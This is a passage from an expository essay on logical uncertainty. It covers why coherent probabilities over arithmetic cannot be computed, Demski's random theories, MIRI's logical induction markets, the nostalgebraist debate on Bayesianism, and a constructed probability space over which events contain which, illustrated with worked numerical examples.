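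Alfred Tarski had proved that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. If a formula could define probabilities that satisfy Gaifman's condition, then "has probability 1" would be such a formula. So these probabilities cannot be defined in the language of arithmetic, let alone computed. They also require more than logical omniscience, since the reasoner has to be certain of true sentences that cannot be proved from the axioms.

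Gaifman and Marc Snir knew about this difficulty when they developed the framework in 1982. They were interested in empirical questions and used arithmetic mainly to state hypotheses about them. They therefore counted a probability function as definable if a formula gives its values on simple empirical sentences, such as "swan 50 is white", because these values determine all the others. Mercier and colleagues object that the definable part then contains no arithmetic except the numerals, although the richer language was meant to provide probabilities for more complex sentences. This is a serious loss for anyone interested in logical uncertainty, because they wanted the arithmetic that is left out.

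### Why no program can calculate coherent probabilities

Dropping Gaifman's condition helps, but not enough. Suppose a program could calculate coherent probabilities to any accuracy we liked, with probability 1 for every theorem. We could use it to build a complete consistent theory:

1. List all the sentences as φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on.
2. Calculate P(φ₁) and P(not φ₁) to more and more decimal places. They add up to 1, so at least one of them will eventually turn out to be above 0. Accept that sentence.
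3. Do the same for φ₂ and "not φ₂", each joined by "and" to the sentence already accepted. Again, at least one of the two combinations has positive probability.
4. Continue through the list.

The accepted sentences never contradict each other or the axioms, because a contradiction has probability 0. They also include every sentence of the language or its negation. We would then have a program that decides which sentences belong to a complete consistent theory containing Peano arithmetic, but the incompleteness theorem shows that no such program exists.

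Mercier and colleagues use this argument, and they also prove that no program can produce lower bounds that rise towards the right value for every sentence. This follows because P(φ) = 1 − P(not φ), so a lower bound for "not φ" gives an upper bound for φ. For example, if P(not φ) is at least 0.28 and P(φ) is at least 0.69, then P(φ) lies between 0.69 and 0.72. Improving both bounds would give P(φ) to any accuracy, which we have just ruled out.

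A program can still go through the list, provisionally accepting each sentence unless it has found a contradiction with the ones accepted earlier, and revise its guesses when a longer search finds one. The guess about any particular sentence changes only finitely many times. The final guesses form a complete consistent theory, which is a coherent assignment of 1s and 0s. Mixing several theories built this way gives less extreme probabilities. For example, if two theories have weights of 0.7 and 0.3, a sentence that only the first contains has probability 0.7.

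The philosopher Hilary Putnam asked for a logic of induction whose language could express scientific hypotheses and whose probabilities were accessible to a computing machine. Mercier and colleagues conclude that guess-and-revise probabilities don't meet the second demand, because no one can tell at any stage how far an estimate is from its final value, or whether it is too high or too low. Statisticians also rely on results about infinitely large samples, but they often know how fast the error shrinks as the sample grows, and nothing comparable is available for guess-and-revise probabilities. As one possible solution, Mercier and colleagues suggest dropping the requirement of certainty about every theorem and requiring only that someone who has learned A and that A implies B can conclude B. This is close to the modus ponens condition Garber imposed in 1983.

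### Learning a law from its instances

One part of Gaifman's condition is hard to give up, namely that someone who will eventually check every instance of a general law should approach certainty about the law as they check more of them. In 2013 Marcus Hutter and colleagues defined a distribution over sentences that was meant to satisfy this requirement and to avoid extreme probabilities for sentences that nobody has proved or refuted. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) calls the distribution quite desirable, but reports that Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved, also in 2013, that no program can approximate it, even by revising its guesses forever. Their result applies to any probabilities that have both properties and are coherent in a very weak sense.

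If probabilities start from Peano's axioms and satisfy Gaifman's condition, they give a sentence like "for every input, there is a step at which this program stops" probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. If a program could approximate these probabilities, guessing "true" whenever the current estimate was above 0.5 would eventually settle on the right answer for each sentence of this form. Computability theorists have shown that no program can do this. Coherent limiting probabilities that start from these axioms and that a program can approach therefore cannot satisfy Gaifman's condition.

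### Demski's random theories

Demski had already described probabilities of this more modest kind in 2012. We build a theory by drawing sentences at random and adding each one if it is consistent with the axioms and the sentences added so far. If we continue forever, the result is a complete, consistent theory, and the probability of a sentence is the chance that it ends up in the theory.

Suppose we can draw only A, "not A", B and "not B", each with equal probability, and the axioms prove that A implies B.

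| First draw | What happens next | Probability of each resulting theory |
|---|---|---|
| A | Only B can join it | A and B: 1/4 |
| B | A or "not A" joins it, with equal chances | A and B: 1/8; B without A: 1/8 |
| not A | B or "not B" joins it, with equal chances | B without A: 1/8; neither: 1/8 |
| not B | Only "not A" can join it | neither: 1/4 |

The probability of A is 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8, and the probability of B is 5/8. B is more probable because it can enter the theory in more ways. Someone who hasn't discovered that A implies B would accept every combination and get 1/2 for each, with a probability of 1/4 for A without B. Discovering the implication rules out A without B and, in this example, lowers the probability of A by 1/8 and raises that of B by the same amount.

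*Inductive Coherence* uses a version that draws programs instead of single sentences. Coin tosses determine the program's code, the program prints a list of sentences, and we add the whole list if it is consistent with the theory so far. Short programs are more likely to come up, so simple claims are more likely to be added early. If a 20-bit program prints just the sentence φ, and the axioms don't refute φ, then the probability of φ is at least 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million.

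Nobody can carry out this procedure exactly, because checking that a list is consistent may require an endless search for a contradiction. The approximation at stage n uses the probabilities that would result from drawing 2ⁿ programs, running each for 2ⁿ steps, and rejecting lists when a proof of at most 2ⁿ symbols leads to a contradiction. These probabilities approach the exact ones as n grows.

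### Coherence before the proof arrives

Coherence in the limit is a weak requirement on its own. Let f be a program that always outputs 0 or 1 but takes longer to run on larger inputs. An approximation could give probability 0.9 to both "f(50) = 0" and "f(50) = 1" until f(50) finishes, then switch to the right answer. It would still be coherent in the limit, but its probabilities would be useless before the program finished, which is when they are needed.

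*Inductive Coherence* therefore adds requirements for the time before the answers arrive. They apply to sequences of sentences that are easy to write down, even if the sentences are hard to prove. More precisely, some program must produce the nth sentence in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Computer scientists call this polynomial time. Write Mₙ(φ) for the probability of φ at stage n. The requirements are:

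- Mₙ of a contradiction approaches 0.
- If each φₙ provably implies φₙ₊₁, then Mₙ(φₙ) settles on some value.
- If exactly one of φₙ, ψₙ and χₙ is provably true for every n, then Mₙ(φₙ) + Mₙ(ψₙ) + Mₙ(χₙ) approaches 1.

The condition on three sentences is enough to give us the inequality for implications. Suppose each φₙ provably implies ψₙ. Then exactly one of "φₙ", "ψₙ and not φₙ" and "not ψₙ" is true, so their probabilities approach a sum of 1. The probabilities of "ψₙ", "not ψₙ" and a contradiction also approach a sum of 1, and the contradiction's share vanishes. Subtracting one sum from the other shows that

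Mₙ(ψₙ) − Mₙ(φₙ) − Mₙ(ψₙ and not φₙ) approaches 0.

The last probability can't be negative, so Mₙ(ψₙ) can fall below Mₙ(φₙ) by at most an error that tends to zero as n grows, even if the proof that φₙ implies ψₙ is too long to have been found by stage n.

The paper proves that its version of Demski's procedure meets all three requirements. It also shows that any procedure meeting them is coherent in the limit, since a sequence may repeat a single sentence forever. But the three requirements don't lead to the sensible price of 0.10 for Savage's bet on a remote digit of pi.

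### A market in sentences

*Logical Induction*, also from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, replaces lists of requirements with a single requirement about betting.

In a market, a program calculates a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence on each day. A share in a sentence is worth 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. Traders can buy or sell any number of shares at the day's prices.

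A deductive process outputs more theorems each day. By day n, it might have output every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.

Traders are programs that place an order each day based on the prices so far. A trader must compute its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n, so it can look for patterns but cannot run every long computation in advance.

Many shares concern sentences that nobody has settled yet, so Garrabrant and colleagues define a trader's profit by considering every way of making sentences true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems published so far. In each case, the trader's cash and shares have a definite value. These cases are much like those that Hacking's reasoner has not ruled out, and their number shrinks as more theorems are published. A trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days and all the cases still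 open on each day, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A market that no polynomial-time trader can exploit is a logical inductor.

Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.50, and the deductive process publishes it on day 10. A trader buys one share a day. By day 9 the trader has paid 4.50, and its shares are worthless in some open cases, so its worst value is −4.50. From day 10 every share is worth 1 in every open case, so the trader has a profit of 50 by day 100 and 500 by day 1,000. This market isn't a logical inductor, because the trader never risks more than 4.50 and its profit grows without limit.

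A trader can also profit from sentences that will never be proved or disproved. Suppose "φ or ψ" is a theorem, but neither φ nor ψ is decidable. A trader who buys ten shares of φ at 0.20 and ten of ψ at 0.30 pays 5. Once the deductive process publishes "φ or ψ", those shares are worth at least 10 in every case that the published sentences leave open.

De Finetti's opponent could use any logical fact, even an unknown one, and needed only one sure profit. In logical induction, the opponent has limited time to think and has to keep winning forever, which makes the requirement weak enough for a program to satisfy.

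### How the prices are found

The algorithm sets prices at which the traders' orders cancel out. Suppose there is only one sentence and one trader, whose order at price p is 10 × (0.7 − p) shares. The trader buys two shares at 0.50, sells two at 0.90, and doesn't trade at 0.70. Now suppose a second, less optimistic trader orders 30 × (0.5 − p) shares. At a price of 0.55, the first buys 1.5 shares and the second sells 1.5. The market takes no position, so it can't lose money to the two combined.

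The full algorithm lists all polynomial-time traders and combines their orders into those of a single "supertrader", which includes more traders each day. It then sets prices at which the supertrader has no reason to trade. Since the supertrader makes no profit, one trader could win without limit only if the others lost without limit, so the algorithm must also cap the traders' losses.

For this to work, orders have to change gradually with the price. Suppose a sentence is true exactly if its own price is below 0.50. A trader that bought at any price below 0.50 and sold at any other price would always be right, and no price would balance its orders. A trader that has to move smoothly from buying to selling does neither at some price in between.

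### Three sentences, one of them true

Let prg be a program that outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, although the axioms don't prove this in general. For any particular n we can prove it by running prg(n), but the running time grows very fast with n. On day n, the market has prices for "prg(n) = 0", "prg(n) = 1" and "prg(n) = 2". Exactly one of these is true, so a bundle with one share of each will be worth 1.

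One possible trader sells a bundle if the three prices add up to more than 1.10 and buys one if they add up to less than 0.90. With invented prices, it would trade as follows.

| Day n | Price of 0 | Price of 1 | Price of 2 | Sum | Order | Profit once prg(n) finishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1.20 | sell a bundle | 0.20 |
| 500 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.85 | buy a bundle | 0.15 |
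| 9,000 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 1.03 | none | none |

Until prg(10) finishes, there are open cases in which all three sentences about it are true. In those cases, the trader would owe 3 after receiving 1.20, a loss of 1.80. To limit its risk, it waits for each bundle to settle before trading again, so it never has more than about 2 at stake. Every bundle earns it at least 0.10.

If the sum were off by more than 0.10 on infinitely many days, the trader's profit would grow without limit, which can't happen in a logical inductor. So after some day the sum stays between 0.90 and 1.10. The same argument works for any other margin, so the sum approaches 1. The proof itself uses a trader that adjusts its orders gradually instead of at a sharp threshold. On day 9,000, prg(9,000) may still need centuries to finish, but the prices for its three possible outputs already add up to about 1.

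The argument doesn't determine how the three prices divide that sum. If the outputs follow a pattern that a trader can find quickly, the prices must reflect it. If the outputs look random to every such trader and half are 0, the price of "prg(n) = 0" approaches 0.50. For the same reason, the price of "this digit of pi is 7" approaches 0.10 for a sequence of remote digits that nobody can predict efficiently, and stays close to that value until someone computes the digit. This agrees with Savage's 0.10, but only for digits far enough along the sequence.

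### Implications between sentences

In the limit, a logical inductor's prices are coherent. If φ provably implies ψ, the final price of φ is at most the final price of ψ, even if both sentences are undecidable. Otherwise a trader could wait for the deductive process to output the implication, then sell φ and buy the cheaper ψ every day, as the opponent does in the California example.

Implications that are easy to list also affect prices long before their proofs appear. Suppose that whenever another program, helper(n), returns an error, prg(n) outputs 0. Then on day n, the price of "prg(n) = 0" is at least the price of "helper(n) returns an error", minus a gap that shrinks to zero as n grows. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this for any linear inequality among a fixed number of sentences, provided a program can generate the inequalities in polynomial time. For example, if exactly three of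 seven sentences are true for every n, their prices eventually add up to about 3, even when it is hard to tell which three are true.

None of this is guaranteed on any particular day. A logical inductor can make the friend's mistake about California and the US any finite number of times. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if we set every price on day 23 to 0. They also describe a market in which, on day 17, the price of "φ and ψ" is 0.12 and the price of ψ is 0.01. Dividing the first price by the second gives φ a conditional probability of 1,200 per cent given ψ. Their definition caps the result at 100 per cent.

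The theorems guarantee that prices will be within 0.01 of where they should be from some day onwards, but put no limit on how late that day is. Until then, prices may depend on which proofs happened to come first. *Logical Induction* describes its algorithm as theoretically interesting but impractical, partly because it uses computing time inefficiently and can't concentrate on the questions that matter for a decision. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, add that how prices change from day to day isn't very transparent.

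The claim that prices outpace deduction is about the number of days, not computing time. Calculating the prices for day n can take longer than running prg(n), and then it would be quicker to run the program. The advantage is real for programs whose running time grows faster than the market's. I doubt that a market like this would ever be quicker for the calculations people care about.

### The price of an entailment

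The final prices never reach 0 or 1 on an undecidable sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this with a trader that starts with 1 and buys one share when the price falls below 1/2, another when it falls below 1/4, another below 1/8, and so on. It never spends more than 1. If the price went to 0, the trader would collect infinitely many shares, each worth 1 if the sentence is true, a possibility that is never ruled out.

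Logical inductors therefore don't satisfy Gaifman's condition. Each sentence "prg(n) outputs 0, 1 or 2" ends up with probability 1, but the probability of "prg outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input" stays below 1, because the axioms neither prove nor refute it.

The entailment statement A ⊢ B means "there is a proof of B from the axioms together with A". If A does entail B, anyone can check the proof, so A ⊢ B is itself a theorem and its price goes to 1. For a sequence of entailments that is easy to write down, the prices get close to 1 before the deductive process finds the proofs.

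If A doesn't entail B, the probability a logical inductor assigns to the statement A ⊢ B converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1, because the axioms can neither prove nor refute the statement. To refute it, they would have to prove that B can't be derived from A. A contradictory system proves everything, so this would also prove that the axioms are consistent, and Gödel showed that consistent axioms of this kind can't prove their own consistency.

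For every pair of sentences A and B, each complete theory contains either A ⊢ B or its negation. The final prices therefore also give a distribution over patterns of entailment, which makes the set of complete theories a second probability space. Entailment is transitive in these patterns because the axioms prove that if A ⊢ B and B ⊢ C, then A ⊢ C, a condition Garber had left optional.

However, the final prices violate Garber's modus ponens condition, which gives "A, and A ⊢ B, and not B" probability 0. By a theorem of Martin Löb, which Levine uses for a different purpose, Peano arithmetic proves "if φ has a proof, then φ is true" only when it proves φ. Let φ be "not A, or B". If A doesn't entail B, the axioms don't prove φ. They therefore can't rule out "A, and A ⊢ B, and not B", so its final price is above 0.

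In the simplest example, A is "0 = 0" and B is "0 = 1". The entailment statement then amounts to "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent", and its limiting probability is above 0 even though the probability of "0 = 1" goes to 0. The positive probability comes from theories with nonstandard numbers, where the number that supposedly codes a proof of "0 = 1" is larger than any ordinary number and doesn't correspond to a proof anyone could write down. Gaifman's condition would exclude these theories, but then no program could compute estimates that converge to the probabilities.

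## A prior over which events contain which, from 2017

A logical inductor assigns a probability to every sentence of arithmetic, including sentences stating that one sentence follows from another. People have no such complete set of probabilities for everyday questions. In June 2017 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2017) argued that this lack undermines the usual case for reasoning with probabilities, and readers of the forum LessWrong debated the argument in 2018. The example of California and the US in 2100 comes from that debate, where nostalgebraist credits it to the writer jadagul.

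### Knowing the implications without a map of them

nostalgebraist criticizes "strong Bayesianism", the view that stating beliefs as probabilities and updating them by the rules is the single correct way to do science and learn from experience. nostalgebraist attributes this view to the physicist E. T. Jaynes and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Some readers replied that nobody holds it in this form, but the main argument doesn't depend on who holds it.

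To follow the rules, a person needs a set of hypotheses and the logical relations among them. The theory assumes that anyone who has a hypothesis in mind also knows how it relates to all the others. The friend in the example doesn't fit this assumption. The friend knows that California can't be a state of a country that doesn't exist, and would say so at once if asked, but a question about the US alone gives the friend no reason to think of California.

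Hacking had excused people who haven't noticed an implication. The complaint here is different, because the friend already knew everything relevant, learns no new logical fact from comparing the two answers, and still gave numbers that no probability distribution fits.

A full map of the hypotheses would be enormous. Ten unrelated statements can be true or false in 1,024 combinations, and the number of events these combinations can form has 309 digits. Without such a map, a person can still read a description of any of these events and see many of its implications, such as that "A and B and C" implies "A and C".

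Instead of a map, people have what nostalgebraist calls a credence generator, a set of rules of thumb that take in a hypothesis and return a feeling of how plausible it is. These feelings are coarse. Someone might feel that event A is very likely, that an unrelated event B is pretty likely, and that "A and B" is also pretty likely. If we translate "very likely" as 0.95 and "pretty likely" as 0.80, the probability of B without A is 0.80 − 0.80 = 0. These numbers are coherent, but they imply that B without A is practically impossible, which the person never believed.

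Someone who spots this can repair it, perhaps by lowering "A and B" to 0.76. nostalgebraist compares such repairs to plugging leaks and expects new inconsistencies to keep appearing, because the person knows so many logical facts and each one restricts the numbers. That makes it doubtful that the numbers described the person's beliefs even roughly. The numbers can still help with a single decision. If a plan is worth carrying out only when A is at least 97 per cent likely, a person can ask whether A feels that likely without making the answer consistent with everything else they believe.

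One defence is that the rules describe an ideal that people can approach. nostalgebraist answers that no known theory defines an approximately complete map, or shows that the theorems in favour of probabilities still hold for one. Making the map also takes effort, so people have to decide whether it's worth making. The criticism doesn't count against another participant's more modest claim that when people find their probabilities break the rules, it's worth looking for the source, as it is when they find a contradiction in their beliefs.

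### Striking out "A and not B"

One commenter told nostalgebraist that ordinary probability could already handle the friend's situation. On this view, people's actual beliefs at each moment are the odds at which they would bet, and plugging a leak is just learning. Before people think about how two sentences are connected, they treat them as if sealed in envelopes. "A implies B" is then the material conditional, which has a probability like any other statement.

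The commenter gave A and B a probability of 0.98 each and treated them as independent, because the person hasn't thought about the connection. When the person notices that A implies B, they drop the case of A without B and rescale the rest, as in Pettigrew's rule. The independence assumption supplies the weights that Pettigrew left open.

| Case | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| California is a US state and the US exists | 0.9604 | 0.9796 |
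| California is a US state and the US does not exist | 0.0196 | 0 |
| The US exists without California | 0.0196 | 0.0200 |
| Neither | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |

California ends up at 0.9796 and the US at 0.9996, so the two are now in the right order.

The commenter admitted that the numbers look fake, because B moved so much more than A. He or she explained that the calculation started from very little knowledge, and that more data would bring the numbers closer to the truth. But the change is bigger than the decimals suggest. The chance that the US won't exist in 2100 fell from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 2,450, although nobody had learned anything about the country's prospects. This happened because assuming independence means that California has a 98 per cent chance of being a US state even if the US has ceased to exist. Removing that impossible case therefore removes nearly all the probability that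 the US comes to an end.

In reply, nostalgebraist conceded that the update is possible and technically Bayesian, but objected that nobody had the beliefs it starts from. To have them, a person would need a probability for every row of the table. Anyone who looks at the second row and asks whether its probability should be 0.0196 will notice the implication. Until then, the rows have no probabilities. Assuming independence isn't neutral about logic either, since it gives the material conditional a probability of 0.9804 instead of the correct value, 1.

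The rejoinder is convincing for California, where looking at the row settles the question. It is weaker for two long computer programs or an unproved conjecture, because someone can ask whether A could be true without B and still not know the answer.

### Events in sealed envelopes

nostalgebraist had not seen a theory with probabilities such as P(A implies B) and asked for the details of one. Garber had proposed one in 1983, but his letter X didn't have to mean "implies". The sealed envelopes suggest a way to give it that meaning. Nobody in the debate wrote down a formal version, so the following is a reconstruction. Each sentence is the label on an envelope with an event inside. A person can understand the label without knowing exactly which outcomes belong to the event.

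The construction has three ingredients:

- An ordinary probability space, in which μ(E) is the probability of an event E.
- A collection of assignments. An assignment m gives each sentence S an event m(S) and treats "and", "or" and "not" as usual, so m(not A) consists of the outcomes outside m(A).
- A distribution Q that gives each assignment a weight. The weights add up to 1.

A person's credence in a sentence is its average probability over the assignments:

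P(S) = the sum of Q(m) × μ(m(S)) over all assignments m.

The probability of a containment, Q(A ⊆ B), is the total weight of the assignments in which m(A) ⊆ m(B). The assignments are therefore the outcomes of the second probability space.

We can now see how much a person's credences in A and B may conflict. In an assignment where m(A) ⊆ m(B), A is no more probable than B. In any other assignment, A's probability exceeds B's by at most 1. The difference P(A) − P(B) is the weighted average of these differences, so

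P(A) − P(B) ≤ 1 − Q(A ⊆ B).

If the person is certain of the containment, this is the rule that A can't be more probable than B. Otherwise A can be more probable than B, but by at most 1 − Q(A ⊆ B), the person's probability that B doesn't contain A. The friend's answers of 0.98 and 0.95 differ by 0.03, so Q(A ⊆ B) can be at most 0.97.

That limit is loose, because reaching it requires assignments with a total weight of 0.03 in which A is certain and B is impossible. If no assignment puts A's probability more than 0.08 above B's, the assignments without containment need a total weight of at least 0.03/0.08 = 0.375 to produce the friend's gap of 0.03, so Q(A ⊆ B) can be at most 0.625.

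But neither figure describes the friend very well. If asked how likely it is that A implies B, the friend would say it was certain, and a Q(A ⊆ B) of 1 rules out 0.98 and 0.95. The friend has failed to think of the implication, which is different from being 97 per cent sure of it. So the rejoinder about the empty rows applies to the second space too. The space is better suited to people who have considered an implication and are still unsure of it.

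With three sentences, containments also restrict one another. Suppose Q(A ⊆ B) is 0.95 and Q(B ⊆ C) is 0.90. Assignments with a weight of 0.05 lack the first containment and assignments with a weight of 0.10 lack the second, so at most 0.15 of the weight lacks either. In all the other assignments A ⊆ B and B ⊆ C both hold, and therefore so does A ⊆ C. In general,

Q(A ⊆ C) ≥ Q(A ⊆ B) + Q(B ⊆ C) − 1.

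Garber had to treat this as an extra requirement, but here it follows from the definition of containment. His modus ponens condition also follows, because every outcome in A is in B when A ⊆ B.

Each assignment makes a purely mathematical statement, such as the Riemann hypothesis, either the sure event or the empty event. A mathematician who is 90 per cent confident in the hypothesis therefore gives a weight of 0.9 to the assignments that make it sure. The ordinary theory could not represent this credence. However, if A and B are both purely mathematical, A ⊆ B fails only when A is sure and B is empty. The material conditional fails in exactly the same assignments, so it has the same probability as the containment. The two probabilities can differ only when at least one of the statements also depends on something outside mathematics.

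### Two programs and a ticket

Suppose someone will draw one of 10,000 numbered tickets, and two computer programs will each accept or reject the number. Let A be "the first program accepts" and B be "the second program accepts". The code of both programs is public, so anyone with enough patience could work out which numbers each one accepts. A reader who has only skimmed the code thinks it equally likely that the programs are unrelated or that the second accepts every number the first does.

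| What the programs do | Tickets if they are unrelated | Tickets if A ⊆ B | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 9,604 | 9,800 | 0.9702 |
| Only the first accepts | 196 | 0 | 0.0098 |
| Only the second accepts | 196 | 100 | 0.0148 |
| Neither accepts | 4 | 100 | 0.0052 |

In the unrelated pattern, A and B are independent and each has probability 0.98. In the other pattern, A has probability 0.98 and B has probability 0.99. The reader's credences are the averages, 0.98 for A and 0.985 for B.

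Q(A ⊆ B) is 0.5, but the material conditional has probability 0.9902, and P(B|A) is 0.9702/0.98 = 0.99. The last two figures are much higher because even unrelated programs will probably both accept the ticket. The averages in the last column don't determine Q(A ⊆ B). A reader who was certain of one pattern with those four probabilities would have the same credences in A, B and every combination of them, but would be certain that A ⊆ B is false.

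Now suppose someone proves from the code that the second program accepts every number the first does. The reader then drops the unrelated pattern, which leaves 0.98 for A and 0.99 for B.

Suppose instead that someone runs both programs on the drawn ticket and reveals only that it isn't one the first accepts and the second rejects. This is the material conditional. The reader removes only the 196 tickets in the second row, whose combined probability is 0.0098 on average. A's new probability is 0.9702/0.9902 and B's is 0.985/0.9902.

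| What the reader has learned | A | B | A ⊆ B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.980 | 0.985 | 0.500 |
| The containment, from a proof | 0.980 | 0.990 | 1 |
| Only the material conditional, from one ticket | 0.980 | 0.995 | 0.505 |

The news about one ticket raises B more than the proof does, even though the proof implies that news. The proof rules out the unrelated pattern, so that pattern no longer affects B. The news is almost as likely if the programs are unrelated, so after the news that pattern keeps nearly half the weight. Within it, the news raises B from 0.98 to 0.9996, just as the commenter's update did for the US. The figure of 0.995 is roughly the average of 0.9996 and 0.99.

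The commenter's update therefore treats the implication about California as information about a single ticket. The friend would notice that one event contains the other, which is true however 2100 turns out. The second space can represent this difference, but its more sensible answer depends on an earlier decision. The probabilities remain 0.98 and 0.99 after the proof because the reader had already decided how probable A and B would be if A ⊆ B. A friend who hasn't thought about the implication hasn't decided this.

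Evidence from single tickets can accumulate, though. Suppose we draw a hundred tickets, putting each one back before the next draw, and never find a number that the first program accepts and the second rejects. Unrelated programs would pass this test with probability 0.9804¹⁰⁰, or about 0.14, so Q(A ⊆ B) rises from 0.5 to about 0.88. The evidence accumulates because the programs stay the same from draw to draw, unlike the hidden coin in van Fraassen's sequences, which has to be tossed again for every draw.

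### Uncertain meanings

Bjorndahl (2025), in *A Logic of Uncertain Interpretation*, reaches a similar construction but starts from doubt about what a statement means. A statement's meaning can vary with the state of the world. In state x, a statement φ means some event φ(x), and φ is true in x if x belongs to that event. φ implies another statement ψ in state x if φ(x) ⊆ ψ(x). Bjorndahl calls this "meaning entailment" and contrasts it with the material conditional.

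In his example, a friend flips a fair coin where you can't see it and says "Heads". You think there is a 60 per cent chance that the friend is reporting accurately, a 20 per cent chance that they are bored and would say "Heads" whatever the coin showed, and a 20 per cent chance that they are bored and would always say "Tails". After you hear "Heads", three states are still possible.

| State | Probability after hearing "Heads" | Did the coin land heads? | Does the report entail heads? |
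|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, and the friend is accurate | 3/5 | yes | yes |
| Heads, and the friend always says "Heads" | 1/5 | yes | no |
| Tails, and the friend always says "Heads" | 1/5 | no | no |

The probability that the coin landed heads is 4/5, but the probability that the report entails it is 3/5. In the second row the report is correct by luck. The material conditional also has probability 4/5, because once you have heard the report, "if the report is true, the coin landed heads" is true exactly when the coin landed heads.

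Bjorndahl uses the 3/5 as a cautious measure of belief. The belief in an event is the probability that the evidence entails it, given that the evidence is true. It is never higher than the ordinary conditional probability and can be much lower. If you were certain from the start that the friend was accurate, the probability of accuracy after the report would be 1, but the belief in it would be 0, because the word "Heads" can't entail that the speaker is accurate.

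These beliefs don't add up like probabilities. After the report, the belief in heads is 3/5 and the belief in tails is 0, but the belief in "heads or tails" is 1. The other 2/5 comes from the possibility that the friend always says "Heads", in which case the report supports neither heads nor tails. Bjorndahl proves that these measures are belief functions in the sense of Dempster–Shafer theory, an alternative to ordinary probability in which evidence can support a set of possibilities without dividing its support among them. For the two programs, the same definition gives a belief of 0.5 in B given A, while the conditional probability is 0.99.

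We can express the second space in this system by letting each state consist of an assignment and an outcome, where the assignment determines which event each sentence means. The second space is then the special case in which the meanings of sentences are independent of the outcome. In the coin example, the meaning of the friend's report depends on the friend's habits, which are part of the state of the world. You could learn about those habits by watching a few more flips, whereas the reader of the two programs already has all the code and needs to work out what follows from it. The mathematics is the same in both cases. It also assumes that the user knows, in every state, which meanings contain which others.

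In a footnote, Bjorndahl considers another way to learn from an uncertain statement. We could update on each of its possible meanings separately, then average the results, weighted by how likely each meaning was. He doesn't pursue this because it raises many difficulties of interpretation. One arises in his own example if the friend always says "Tails". The statement "Heads" then means the empty event, and we can't condition on an event with probability 0. With the second space, we avoid this problem by averaging before learning anything and then conditioning on assignments and outcomes together.

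### Incoherent beliefs about containments

One of nostalgebraist's objections to the commenter also applies to Q. Even if probabilities such as P(A implies B) make sense, people don't already know them and have to guess them with the same rules of thumb that produced the incoherent answers.

These guesses can also contradict one another. Suppose someone gives A ⊆ B and B ⊆ C a probability of 0.9 each, but gives A ⊆ C only 0.7. The inequality for chains requires at least 0.8. An opponent can sell this person bets on the first two containments for 1.8 and buy a bet on A ⊆ C for 0.7, leaving the opponent 1.1 ahead. If A ⊆ B and B ⊆ C both hold, the opponent pays out 2, collects 1 and keeps 0.1. If at most one of them holds, the opponent pays out at most 1 and keeps at least 0.1.

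We could excuse the person by adding a third space, for uncertainty about how the containments are related. The person gives "A ⊆ B and B ⊆ C" a probability of at least 0.8 and A ⊆ C a probability of 0.7. By the same reasoning as for the friend's two answers, they can be at most 90 per cent sure that the two containments guarantee A ⊆ C. But probabilities in the third space can be incoherent too, so we would need a fourth space, and so on.

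This regress does not defeat the approach, because coherence is easier to achieve in the second space than in the original one. Coherence in the original space depends on facts about whatever the sentences describe, such as California or the remainders of square numbers. In the second space, it requires only knowing how sets can contain one another, and the rules for this are the same for every subject. A computer can check these rules for a short list of sentences.

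Still, the friend also knew the implication that the answers violated. Someone who didn't think of California when asked about the US may just as easily fail to think of B when asked whether A ⊆ C. The second space reduces the number of rules people need to know, but it doesn't make them remember a rule at the right moment.

### The number of possible patterns

The second space also takes a lot of work to specify. For three events there are six questions of the form "does this event contain that one?", and 64 combinations of yes and no. Only 29 of these are possible orderings, because if one event contains a second, and the second contains a third, then the first must contain the third. The number of possible orderings grows quickly as we add events.

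| Events | Combinations of yes and no | Possible containment orderings | Ways for truth-table rows to be possible or impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 15 |
| 3 | 64 | 29 | 255 |
| 4 | 4,096 | 355 | 65,535 |
| 5 | 1,048,576 | 6,942 | 4,294,967,295 |

An ordering records only which of the listed events contain which others. It doesn't record whether A and B exclude each other, or whether they jointly cover C, as they did in the example of the hidden number and its square. To include these facts, we must specify which rows of the truth table are possible. The last column counts the ways to do this, given that at least one row must be possible.

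Each pattern also needs its own probabilities. A truth table for two events takes three numbers, since the fourth row gets whatever is left. A distribution over the four orderings of two events takes eleven, three for the weights and eight for the probabilities within the orderings. This may be the most damaging objection, because the argument began with people who can't write down one complete map of their hypotheses, and Q requires them to assign probabilities to all the possible maps.

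Giving every ordering the same weight would avoid choosing thousands of numbers, but the results would depend on which sentences are on the list. With only A and B, two of the four orderings have A ⊆ B, so its probability is 1/2. If we add an unrelated sentence C, A ⊆ B holds in 12 of the 29 orderings, so its probability falls to about 0.41 even though we have learned nothing about A or B.

Giving weight to only a few patterns is more practical. The reader of the two programs needed five numbers: one weight and the probabilities of A and B in each pattern. With ten patterns for five sentences, one must choose nine weights instead of 6,941. Someone with a few definite suspicions about how the sentences are related could probably do this.

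But any pattern left out has a weight of 0, and no later discovery can raise it. In both of the reader's patterns, the second program accepts some number that the first does not. If somebody proved from the code that the first program accepts every number the second does, the proof would rule out both patterns. The reader could not update Q by conditioning and would need to invent a new Q. Surprising proofs are common in mathematics, so this could happen often.

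Using only a few patterns can also link unrelated questions. Suppose the reader adds another pair of programs, C and D, and keeps only two patterns, one in which A ⊆ B and C ⊆ D both hold and one in which neither does. A proof that settles whether A ⊆ B then also makes the reader certain about whether C ⊆ D. To keep the questions separate, the reader needs four patterns for two pairs and 1,024 for ten pairs.

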